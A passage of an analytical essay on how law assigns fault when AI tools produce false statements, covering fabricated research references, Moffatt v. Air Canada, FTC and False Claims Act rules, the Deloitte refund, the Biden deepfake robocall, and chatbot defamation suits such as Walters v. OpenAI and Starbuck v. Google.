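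The candidate and a supervisor blamed repeated revisions, translation and a language-editing company. The company replied that it was careful about changing references and always returned its edits as tracked changes. The institution's ethics committee did not believe the two researchers. It thought AI was clearly the more likely cause, but saw no need to decide whether it was, because so many errors could not be the result of ordinary carelessness. It found that both had committed misconduct.

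In the appeal, the candidate denied using AI and blamed "mess and carelessness" and a failing memory. The first authors named in the references were real people working in the field, so correct references would have been easy to write. The candidate argued that this showed an honest belief that the references were right. This is a fair argument against deliberate fabrication, but a grossly negligent person could hold the same belief.

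The national committee reversed the finding. It held that the candidate had broken the norms of research ethics, but not seriously. It recommended replacing the articles with corrected versions rather than retracting them.

So two neighbouring countries with similar rules reached opposite results over invented references in introductions. But the cases differed, because Bonde was a senior researcher and his manuscript also contained invented text.

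### Counting invented references

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led the best-known count of fabricated references, which *The Lancet* published in May 2026. He used to be fairly confident about his own references. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview for a Chinese newspaper (林, 2026), he said he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had then checked every citation because he knew about hallucinations. An editor still questioned one, which was a fake that the chatbot had added and he had missed.

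His team examined 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers with more than 125 million references. The main difficulty was false alarms. Software that wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 10,000 would produce about 12,500 false warnings. The team therefore checked references in several stages, including screening by a language model, and had people review the results. Topaz put the system's accuracy at 91%.

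The number of invented references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. With an accuracy of 91%, those figures may include some errors, but false alarms could explain the increase only if they had risen as steeply. Topaz notes that the study did not establish the cause. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, but businesses that sell ready-made papers may also have contributed.

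The rate of fabricated references in early 2026 is still about one in 9,000, if those papers had as many references as the average paper in the study. Most references presumably either didn't come from a chatbot or were checked. Where a reference came from matters for recklessness because the risk depends on it. Asking a chatbot to find a reference is much riskier than copying one from a published article, which is fairly safe.

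In May, Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions, listed an analysis that found invented references in one in 277 papers from 2026. If that is the same study, the affected papers had an average of about 1.6 invented references each. One or two could easily be carelessness. But Topaz describes a cancer-journal paper in which 18 of the 30 references his team checked were fake.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in a biomedical archive and three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. Yin conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. They were especially common in papers by small and early-career teams. Preprint server moderation and journal publication each caught only a fraction of them.

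### What journals do about it

A journal can retract a paper without proving anyone's state of mind. Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial about academic freedom from the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* after the journal's editors could not explain its fake references, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026).

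*谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes three other retractions. In July 2026 *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain by two Israeli researchers. They had given Microsoft Copilot the PubMed numbers of the papers they wanted to cite and asked it for formatted references. Most of the references could not be found in public databases. The researchers had also used AI to make a figure, which the journal bans.

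The authors admitted that they had not checked the references, but it is doubtful that they were reckless in ORI's sense. They had started from identification numbers for papers they meant to cite, and formatting references looks like clerical work. Stephen Aarons made a similar assumption about summarising in the New Mexico murder appeal. An American high-school student took a more obvious risk by using AI to find sources and submitting them unverified. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted the student's paper in May, and also had evidence of manipulated peer review.

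The third retraction, in December 2025, was of a study of fertility in Hong Kong with a doctoral student as first author and a professor as corresponding author. The professor asked for the retraction and gave up his post as an associate dean. The University of Hong Kong said it would deal with the student under its disciplinary procedures.

That paper lasted two months. In November 2025, another Springer Nature journal published a paper that cited a non-existent *Nature* article, attributed to one of Retraction Watch's founders. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that the journal had still done nothing a year later. Such delays are normal. When Topaz's team did its count, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted.

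### Whether negligence should be misconduct

A US trial judge can fine a lawyer under Rule 11 for unreasonably failing to check citations, at least when an opponent asks. A researcher who fails in the same way has not committed research misconduct under federal rules, but could still have the paper retracted. eCFR's *Title 42*, the government's online text of the regulations, does not limit how universities handle lesser wrongdoing, so they can also act.

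There are good reasons not to count negligence as misconduct. A finding of misconduct can end a career. In May 2026 ORI announced that it had debarred a former Rice University scientist for 15 years, a penalty that would be far too harsh for one unchecked reference. Investigating every case would also be a lot of work if one paper in 277 has a fake reference. And science depends on authors reporting their own mistakes, which they would do less often if carelessness counted as misconduct.

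The opposing argument is that the milder remedies are rarely applied. Leaving careless references to journals is reasonable only if journals correct them. In Topaz's count, reviews had the highest rate of fake references, at 16.7 per 10,000 papers compared with 10.6 for other papers, and doctors' treatment guidelines rely on reviews. An opponent and a judge may look for wrong citations in a court brief, but a published paper may have no one in either role.

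It seems right to exclude negligence from misconduct, but wrong to neglect corrections. A journal can correct a reference without deciding what the paper's author was thinking, so fixing a careless author's paper doesn't require finding the author guilty of misconduct. Denmark has a useful middle category, questionable research practice, which universities handle themselves.

ORI's exclusion of background references that someone invented on purpose is harder to defend. It follows the rule's focus on data and results, and a fake reference in an introduction may not change any result. But an author who invents one knowingly misleads readers into thinking that evidence exists. HHS could cover such references by amending the definition of fabrication, while still requiring at least recklessness.

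Automated checks may make the question arise less often. The *Science* journals already use software to check references and had found no fakes in their published papers, according to a spokesperson cited by 李 and 梅. By late November, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Catching a fake before publication protects readers, but the author may still be held responsible. The Board found misconduct in Bonde's case even though his editor had caught the problem.

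## False statements by businesses using AI

A customer who loses money because of a company's false statement usually wants the money back, regardless of what anyone at the company knew or intended. Much of the law on business statements therefore allows a remedy without proof that anyone lied. Mental state matters more when the law goes beyond compensation to punishment.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

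Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt went to the airline's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt flew at full price and then spent months asking for the reduction. An employee eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

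The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to show that the business owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The claimant doesn't have to show that anyone at the business knew the statement was false.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not say why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on it. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest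 and fees.

The finding of negligence is the least supported part of the decision. Air Canada gave Rivers no evidence about how the chatbot was built, tested or monitored. He mostly explained why Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another, which concerns the customer's care, not the company's. In effect, he inferred carelessness from the wrong answer. That was reasonable against a company that had the correct policy on its website and offered no evidence of its precautions, but it comes close to liability without fault.

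*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, is also a weak precedent. In a message to a mailing list for legal academics, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024) describes it as a milestone, but one that builds on earlier law about pre-programmed tools. The chatbot may have been such a tool, since Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If an employee had typed the wrong answer into its script, the negligence would be easy to see.

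Carelessness would be harder to see with a language model, because no employee can read each answer before the customer does. Any carelessness must have been in earlier decisions, such as letting the model answer questions about refunds or failing to test it on those questions. A company could make those decisions sensibly and still mislead someone. Under Rivers's approach, the company would probably have to produce evidence of its precautions, since customers have no access to that evidence.

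Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them. The tribunal therefore did not decide whether a company can avoid liability by telling customers not to trust its chatbot.

### Deceptive claims and fake reviews

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under the FTC Act. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the business meant to deceive anyone, or even that it was careless.

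The FTC can order a business to stop making false statements, but recovering money from it is harder. The agency has said that the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* hindered its efforts to recover money for consumers, according to NutraIngredients' *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024). Rules on specific practices help because breaking one can lead to civil penalties. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bans buying and selling fake reviews, among other things.

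The FTC's rule on fake reviews covers reviews by people who don't exist, and *FTC Finalizes Rule on “Fake Reviews”*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, gives AI-generated reviews as an example. A real customer who uses a chatbot to tidy up an honest review presumably doesn't break the rule, unless the chatbot adds experiences the customer never had.

What the FTC has to show about the business's state of mind depends on the conduct and on what the agency wants.

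| Conduct or consequence | What the FTC must show about the business's state of mind | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive claim under the FTC Act | Nothing | A shop's chatbot wrongly tells customers that a blender is dishwasher-safe |
| Writing, creating or selling a fake review | Nothing beyond the falsehood itself | Marketing software posts praise from invented customers |
| Buying reviews or publishing testimonials | That the business knew or should have known they were fake | A shop buys 200 glowing reviews of a product it has not yet shipped |
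| Civil penalty for breaking the rule | Actual knowledge, or knowledge that the circumstances imply | The shop carries on after an official warning |

Someone who makes up a customer by hand knows the customer is fake, so a separate test of knowledge would add little. But with AI, a business could ask software for "some testimonials", expecting it to pick out real ones, and publish testimonials the software had made up. The business might then have broken the rule without knowing it, and its state of mind would matter mainly to the penalty.

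"Should have known" is a negligence test, and the FTC's rule on fake reviews has exceptions for businesses that could not reasonably have known. According to BCLP's *What the FTC's Final Rule Means for Fake Reviews, Testimonials* (2024), the exceptions cover reviews that result from general requests to large groups of customers, and reviews that a business merely hosts and did not buy.

The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) sets out the knew-or-should-have-known test and the threat of civil penalties. Like Steven Feldman after his opponent's email in *Flycatcher*, a business that receives the warning letter will find it hard to claim ignorance. Enforcement depends on the agency's willingness to act, however, because the FTC says the rule gives private individuals no right to sue.

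### Claims for public money

The US Congress passed the False Claims Act during the Civil War to stop suppliers from cheating the army. Either the government or a private person can sue under it for civil penalties and three times the government's loss, as Murray explains in *Seeking More Scienter*. The defendant must have acted "knowingly", which the U.S. Code (2010) defines as acting with actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. The Act does not require specific intent to defraud. Negligence and innocent mistakes are not enough, as the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. C.W. Roen Construction* (1999) confirms.

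Suppose a contractor uses an AI tool to turn staff notes into invoices, and the tool adds 40 hours that nobody worked, at $150 an hour. If a manager notices the error and sends the invoice anyway, she has actual knowledge. If she suspects a problem and tells her staff not to compare the invoice with the time sheets, that is deliberate ignorance. If she knows that the tool sometimes invents hours and sends the invoice unread, that is probably reckless disregard. In each case the government could recover $18,000 under the False Claims Act, which is three times the overcharge, plus penalties. If she compares the invoice with the time sheets but overlooks the extra hours, she is at most negligent, and the government would presumably have to use some other law to ask for its $6,000 back.

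Akin Gump's *False Claims Act Knowledge Element After Schutte* describes the Supreme Court's *Schutte* decision, which concerned whether pharmacies had reported their "usual and customary" prices. A lower court had held that the pharmacies could not have acted knowingly if a reasonable person could have read that phrase their way. The Supreme Court disagreed and looked at what the pharmacies themselves had believed. By the same reasoning, a contractor whose staff distrusted an AI tool could not defend itself by arguing that another reasonable contractor would have trusted it. A contractor that sincerely trusted the tool would have a much better defence, even if the trust was foolish.

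The Act is harder to apply to an AI-written report than to an invoice. An invented footnote in the report makes the bill for it false only if the bill implies that the report met some standard. The falsehood must also matter to the decision to pay.

### Deloitte's partial refund

In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules for penalising jobseekers. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's published report cited academic papers that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to Fortune (2025). Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media.

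According to the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025), a journalist told the department in August 2025 that the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed. The report also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title.

Australia's employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte then told the finance department that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte claimed that it had told the employment department the cause, but Tania Rishniw, a senior official there, objected. She said that Deloitte's staff had apologised at once but had mentioned only poorly transcribed references, not AI. She asked for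 the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back, and Deloitte refunded it.

That was about 22% of the contract price. Rishniw cited the quality of the report and Deloitte's admission that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. Neither reason required her to decide whether anyone had been reckless. Deloitte corrected the report and maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected.

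If the False Claims Act had applied, Deloitte's liability for triple damages would have depended on whether it was reckless. Those damages would be about A$293,000 if the government's loss were measured by the final instalment. But the public evidence suggests negligence more than recklessness. As in the *PNAS* retraction, the staff may have seen formatting citations as clerical work, and a policy about telling clients does not show that they suspected the references were false. A court would want to know whether anyone had noticed the tool inventing sources and carried on.

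Deloitte's explanation about poor transcription resembles the "typographical errors" explanation in *LNU*, although nobody has found that Deloitte's staff knew theirs was incomplete when they gave it.

### The Biden robocall

The US Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes 9,581 calls to potential voters in New Hampshire two days before the state's presidential primary in January 2024. An AI imitation of President Biden's voice told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election". Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, paid a street magician $150 to make the recording, and had the calls display the phone number of a local Democrat who was campaigning for people to write in Biden's name. Kramer never claimed that AI had misled him, and he later told investigators, "I believe in my actions and I did them deliberately."

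Three official proceedings followed. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a law against knowingly sending misleading caller ID information with intent to defraud or cause harm. It set the fine at $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls its staff had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious.

In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted a consultant of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate over AI robocalls that mimicked Biden. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reports that the consultant admitted organising the calls and testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI.

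Then three voters won a civil case against him. Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc calculated basic damages of $2,500 for each voter in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). She recommended tripling this to $7,500 because he had acted knowingly and wilfully, and a district judge approved her recommendation in the same court's *Order* (2025).

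Saint-Marc explained in a footnote that the acquittal did not prevent civil liability, because the statutes were different and the burden of proof was lower. Being 80% sure of the facts is enough to find for a civil claimant but not to convict a defendant. The lower burden probably explains little of the difference in outcomes here, since Kramer had admitted almost everything he did.

The definitions of the offences probably mattered more. New Hampshire's voter suppression statute, *Bribing; Intimidation; Suppression*, requires a knowing attempt to use deceptive information to deter someone from voting. Kramer argued that the law did not apply because the state's primary was a meaningless straw poll that the national Democratic Party had not approved. According to News-Press NOW, the judge let jurors hear about the dispute with the party because it was relevant to Kramer's motive and intent.

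The impersonation offence in the New Hampshire General Court's *Provisions for Purity of Elections* applies to callers who falsely represent themselves as "a candidate for office". It does not mention knowledge or intent. The defence replied that the recording never gave Biden's name and that he was not a declared candidate. Both arguments concerned what Kramer had done rather than what he knew. They would have been little use against the FCC, whose case depended on a false phone number. The jury gave no reasons, so nobody can be sure which argument worked.

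The criminal trial was also the only one of the three proceedings in which Kramer put up a defence. He confirmed receiving the FCC's notice but gave no substantive reply, and he did not appear in the civil case. The civil court therefore treated the voters' factual allegations as true and relied on the FCC's findings as evidence that he had acted knowingly. Both findings of deliberate deception are well supported by his own statements, but neither was tested at trial.

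Kramer does not yet have to pay the $6 million fine. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that, under a June 2026 Supreme Court decision, nobody has to pay such a penalty unless the Justice Department wins a jury trial, at which the FCC's factual findings carry no weight. The department has until September 2029, five years after the order, to sue Kramer. In November 2025 he was refusing to pay either the FCC or the voters, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

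Lingo Telecom, a phone company that carried some of the calls, had by then agreed to pay $1 million to settle, but the man who planned the deception had not settled. The FCC had accused Lingo of breaking rules on caller ID authentication, not of knowing that the voice was fake.

### Whether careful businesses should pay

The main argument for liability without fault is that customers cannot see how a business runs its AI. Moffatt could use a screenshot to prove that the chatbot's answer was wrong. Proving that Air Canada had tested the chatbot badly would have required internal records and perhaps an expert, in a dispute over C$880. The business also chose the tool, profits from it and can spread the cost of mistakes across all its customers.

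A careful business still pays less than a careless one under this approach. Suppose a chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year, 0.5% of its answers mislead a customer, and each misled customer loses $200. Safeguards costing $30,000 would cut the error rate to 0.1%. The table assumes that every misled customer makes a claim and that a negligent business pays for all its errors.

| Yearly cost | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
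| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards | $0 | $30,000 |
| Customers' losses | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Business's total under liability without fault | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Business's total under a negligence rule | $100,000 | $30,000 |

The careful business saves money under either rule, but a negligence rule leaves the remaining $20,000 of losses with the customers, who were not careless either.

The comparison also makes the negligence rule look better than it is, because it assumes that customers can prove negligence. If only one in ten could, a business without safeguards would pay $10,000 and would have no financial reason to spend $30,000 on safeguards. Under liability without fault, customers would only have to prove that the answer was wrong. Many people would not bother to claim $200 under either rule, which is a good reason to have a regulator as well.

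The objection is stronger when the business can do little to reduce the error rate. A small shop that buys a chatbot from a vendor may only be able to use it or switch it off. If the shop has to pay for every mistake, it may switch off a service that helps its customers more than it harms them. Liability without fault also suits a shop answering questions about its own prices better than it suits the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, because the developer's liability for defamatory output raises separate questions of fault.

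Having to compensate a customer is also different from being punished. A careful airline can absorb C$650 for a wrong answer about fares, but calling the airline a fraud would be unfair and, on the evidence in *Moffatt*, untrue. The rules on civil penalties for fake reviews and triple damages for false claims mostly reflect this difference by requiring some form of knowledge or recklessness. The FTC Act is less clear, because "deceptive" covers both a swindler and a shop whose well-tested chatbot got one answer wrong.

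## Defamation by chatbots and the fault of their developers

A chatbot's answer can harm someone who has never used the chatbot, for instance by falsely accusing them of a crime. The usual legal claim is defamation, and in the United States the fault that claimants must prove depends on who they are. Private individuals generally have to show negligence. Public figures have to show "actual malice", which means that the defendant, spiteful or not, knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. As in the *Model Penal Code*, recklessness requires awareness of the risk. Public figures must also meet a higher standard of proof than civil courts normally require. Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* explains that their evidence of actual malice must be clear and convincing.

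Courts developed these tests for publishers such as newspapers, where someone normally reads a sentence before publication. Nobody at OpenAI or Google reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, and the law does not treat the model as having a mind, so a court must ask what the people behind it knew. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) explained that actual malice must be "brought home" to the individuals responsible for the publication. If a complaints clerk knows that an accusation is false but the engineers who could stop it have never heard of the complaint, there may be no actual malice, even though the company had all the information it needed, because the clerk is not responsible for the publication and the engineers do not know the accusation is false.

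### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group on whose board he sat. The foundation had accused Washington State's attorney general of harassing it over its politics. Riehl already had a copy of the complaint, which set out the foundation's claims.

According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages Riehl pasted in. When he then gave it a link to the whole complaint, it replied that it could not open documents on the internet, but it produced a summary after he tried again. According to this summary, the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, supposedly the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, of embezzling its money. Walters was a radio host, and the real complaint did not mention him. When Riehl asked for news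 reports about the case, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the lawsuit began. Within an hour and a half, Riehl knew the accusation was false.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia trial court ruled for the company without a trial, holding that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, Riehl knew from experience that it sometimes made things up, and ChatGPT's replies had indicated that it could not read the document. Those replies are better evidence than the general disclaimer because they concerned this particular answer, though someone who had only asked who Mark Walters was might not have seen anything like them.

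Cason also found no negligence. Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and that OpenAI had done less. He offered evidence of neither, and did not rebut an expert who called the company's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would hallucinate. Cason replied that such a rule would be strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every mistake no matter how much care it took.

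Actual malice was even harder to prove for Walters, whom Cason classed as a public figure. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) reports Cason's finding that OpenAI's staff could not have known that this particular answer was likely to be wrong. Knowing that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes did not amount to actual malice.

Walters also admitted that the answer had not harmed him. He could not claim punitive damages, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, as Georgia law requires. The case is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a claimant who had lost business or had complained to the developer first.

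### Careless design

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results. The complaint, described in PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, alleges that former customers cancelled contracts after reading that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million.

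The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes this case as much stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River does not seem to be a public figure and has evidence of real losses. If it is not a public figure, it would need to prove only negligence. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had tried to move it to federal court too late. The ruling did not address fault.

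To prove negligence, Wolf River will presumably have to identify something that Google should have done differently. An outside brief in *Walters* urged the court to ask whether Walters had identified a design decision that would have prevented the false output, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*. Wolf River alleges that the summary cited several web pages, none of which contained the accusation. It could perhaps argue that Google should have had software compare each accusation with the linked pages and withhold any that they did not support. Wolf River would still need evidence that such a check was practical in 2024 and would have caught this error.

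Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, examine other design choices, including systems that only quote existing text and systems that decline to answer when they lack information. They oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage specific investments in safer designs. Design may also affect whether developers can use Section 230, the US statute that shields websites from liability for what others post. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, say the statute does not protect AI-generated content. A system that only displayed other people's words would presumably have a stronger claim to protection than one that composes its own summaries.

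*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out a weakness in a negligence test that compares a developer with its competitors. OpenAI is so dominant that it essentially sets the industry standard, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller developers may not. The Hand test would make more sense, because under it even the most careful company can be negligent if the whole industry skips a cheap check.

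### Release despite known errors

Every developer knows that its model will produce some false statements. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a day about named people, and one answer in 1,000 contains an invented accusation. The developer can be practically certain that about 1,000 answers a day will contain one. But a defamation claim is about a particular statement, and any particular answer has only a 0.1% chance of containing an invented accusation.

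In *Flycatcher*, it was enough that the lawyer knew his use of AI would produce some faulty citations. The same reasoning would make every chatbot developer culpable for every false accusation. But the lawyer could have checked his 60 citations before filing them, while a developer cannot have people check a million answers a day. The brief in *Walters* also warned that basing liability only on general awareness of hallucinations would raise serious First Amendment concerns, since companies might stop offering their tools to the public.

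A narrower version of the theory is more promising. Error rates vary by question, and Henderson and colleagues explain that models are more likely to guess about people who rarely appear in their training data. An older version of ChatGPT falsely stated that Lemley, one of the paper's authors, had misappropriated trade secrets, perhaps because he had written about trade secret law. If a developer's own tests found that 60% of the crimes its chatbot attributed to little-known people were invented, the developer would know that any such accusation was probably false, even without seeing it. Letting the chatbot answer those questions anyway would look like recklessness in the sense that defamation law requires, but Walters had no evidence of this kind.

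### Notice of a specific falsehood

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 and settled in August, so no court ruled on that claim. He then took an advisory role with Meta, according to Brittain (2025) in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*. He sued Google in October.

Starbuck says he first complained in December 2023, when he told Google and its chief executive in a public post that the company's chatbot, Bard, had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him but wrote two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. In July and August 2025 he sent two letters that reached Google's legal department. His lawsuit concerns 22 outputs, the first from two days after the second letter. They include claims that he had raped a minor, had taken part in the January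 6 riot at the US Capitol and had shot a man in the leg.

Google replied that Starbuck had misused its tools to provoke these answers and had not named anyone who was misled. In July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. Adams had not seen the letters, but reasoned that they might have identified the same false statements and reached the people responsible for Google's AI, who might then have failed to act when they could have. That possibility was enough, because at this stage Delaware courts ask only whether a claim could succeed, not whether it is likely to. The ruling lets Starbuck look for evidence but is not a finding that Google was at fault.

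Notice is still the strongest basis for actual malice, because it can turn general knowledge that a model errs into knowledge that one particular statement is false. It matters more for a chatbot than for a newspaper, because a newspaper has usually printed the story by the time it receives a complaint, and what it learns later doesn't change what it knew when it published. A chatbot produces a new answer each time someone asks. If Google knew on August 12 that an accusation was false and its chatbot repeated it on August 20, Google had that knowledge before the repetition.

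This also answers a possible defence listed in Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?*, that a hallucination involves no human choice and so cannot involve actual malice. That may be true of the first false answer, but after a clear complaint someone has to decide whether to investigate, block the statement or leave the system as it is.

However, a letter about one falsehood does not prove knowledge of another. Four of the 22 outputs linked Starbuck to the January 6 riot. If his letters complained about that claim, they are good evidence that Google knew of the falsehood in those four outputs, but much weaker evidence that it knew of the false claim about the shooting, which first appears on his list in October. He could argue that so many invented crimes should have alerted Google to a general problem with answers about him, but he would need to show that the people responsible actually drew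 that conclusion.

Google also objected that Starbuck had not explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams did not yet require this explanation, but it may become important. A developer cannot delete a sentence from a model as a newspaper can from its website, because the model may produce the same accusation in different words. The developer may have to filter answers about the person or stop the chatbot from answering some questions about them. If neither worked, the developer would still be choosing to keep publishing the answers, though perhaps less culpably than if it had ignored the letters.

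Some of Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. He relies on statements by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Adams would not rule out that these statements were accurate. The Volokh Conspiracy considers a chatbot's admissions a red herring and doubts they are evidence at all, which seems right. A chatbot's account of its engineers' motives needs support from documents or witnesses.

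Adams also noted that fabricated sources can support a finding of actual malice. That makes sense for a reporter, who knows when he has made up a source. But when a language model makes one up, that is not evidence that anyone at Google knew.

### The Munich injunction

A German case also involved notice. According to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam" to searches for the publisher Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond, and people who did so saw an AI summary saying that the company was known for dubious business practices. The AI had confused the publishers with other companies. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation, a first* reports that the publishers sent Google a formal legal warning, but a later search, on February 10, 2026, produced a similar answer.

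On May 28, 2026, a Munich regional court held Google directly liable and ordered it to stop. Each violation of the order could cost Google up to €250,000, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* (2026). The ruling is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal.

An order to stop protects the publishers from future statements, so it does not require proof that anyone was careless or dishonest, just as a journal can correct a fake reference without such proof. Damages for past harm would be a separate question. As of October 2025, no court in the United States had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

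### Whether warnings are enough

Developers argue that users know chatbots make mistakes and that disclaimers remind them. Cason accepted a version of this argument in *Walters*. In Munich, Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument, according to Connor's report for the German broadcaster DW. The court found that the summary was a self-contained statement that gave readers no sign it was unreliable.

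*Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (Law360, 2025) reports that Walters compared OpenAI to a "neighborhood gossip" who says a story may not be true and then tells it anyway. The comparison is fair when a disclaimer appears with every answer. If 999 answers in 1,000 are sound, a warning on all of them does not help a reader identify the bad one. Wolf River's customers, if its complaint is accurate, believed what they read and cancelled their contracts. Developers also want people to rely on their products. After the Munich ruling, a Google spokesperson said the vast majority of AI Overviews were accurate, which gives readers a reason to trust the overviews.

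This defence should weaken as AI tools become more reliable. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects that as users' trust grows, courts may find it harder to conclude that a reasonable user would not take an answer as fact. Tedone also considers a claim like Walters's in England, where the claimant must show serious harm to their reputation. A statement that one person read and did not believe would probably fail that test, regardless of the disclaimer.

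Adams postponed deciding what effect Google's disclaimers had, because there was no evidence yet of what users had seen. Even if a disclaimer affects how readers understand an accusation, it should carry little weight in deciding actual malice once the developer knows the accusation is false. A newspaper that printed a story it knew was untrue could not excuse itself with a note that its stories sometimes contain errors.

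### The effect on useful speech

AEI's article defends *Walters* as good policy because the decision rewards developers for warning users and reducing errors, and encourages journalists to check what chatbots produce. Broader liability could lead developers to block all answers about real people, including accurate ones about politicians and companies. A developer facing a lawsuit would have little reason to consider the public's loss of useful information.

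But if a disclaimer is enough by itself, a developer that has written one has less legal reason to reduce errors. A business such as a solar contractor with cancelled contracts also cannot protect itself by checking the chatbot's answer, because its customers are the ones reading it.

Liability after notice avoids much of this problem, because a developer would have to investigate specific complaints rather than guarantee every answer. But people who did commit fraud can also write to Google and claim that the accusation is false. If every letter exposed a developer to damages, it would be safest to remove whatever anyone complained about. A denial alone should therefore not prove that the developer knew a statement was false, just as a newspaper does not have to believe everyone who denies a story.

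Many hallucinations are easier to check than an ordinary disputed story. Google could have checked its summary about Wolf River by looking for the supposed lawsuit and reading the cited pages, without investigating the company's sales practices. A complaint that identifies the output and explains why the cited source does not support it gives the developer much better reason to act than a general protest about bias. A court finding that the statement is false would be a stronger reason still, because the developer would then have more than the complainant's word.

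## When an AI agent makes a statement nobody reviewed

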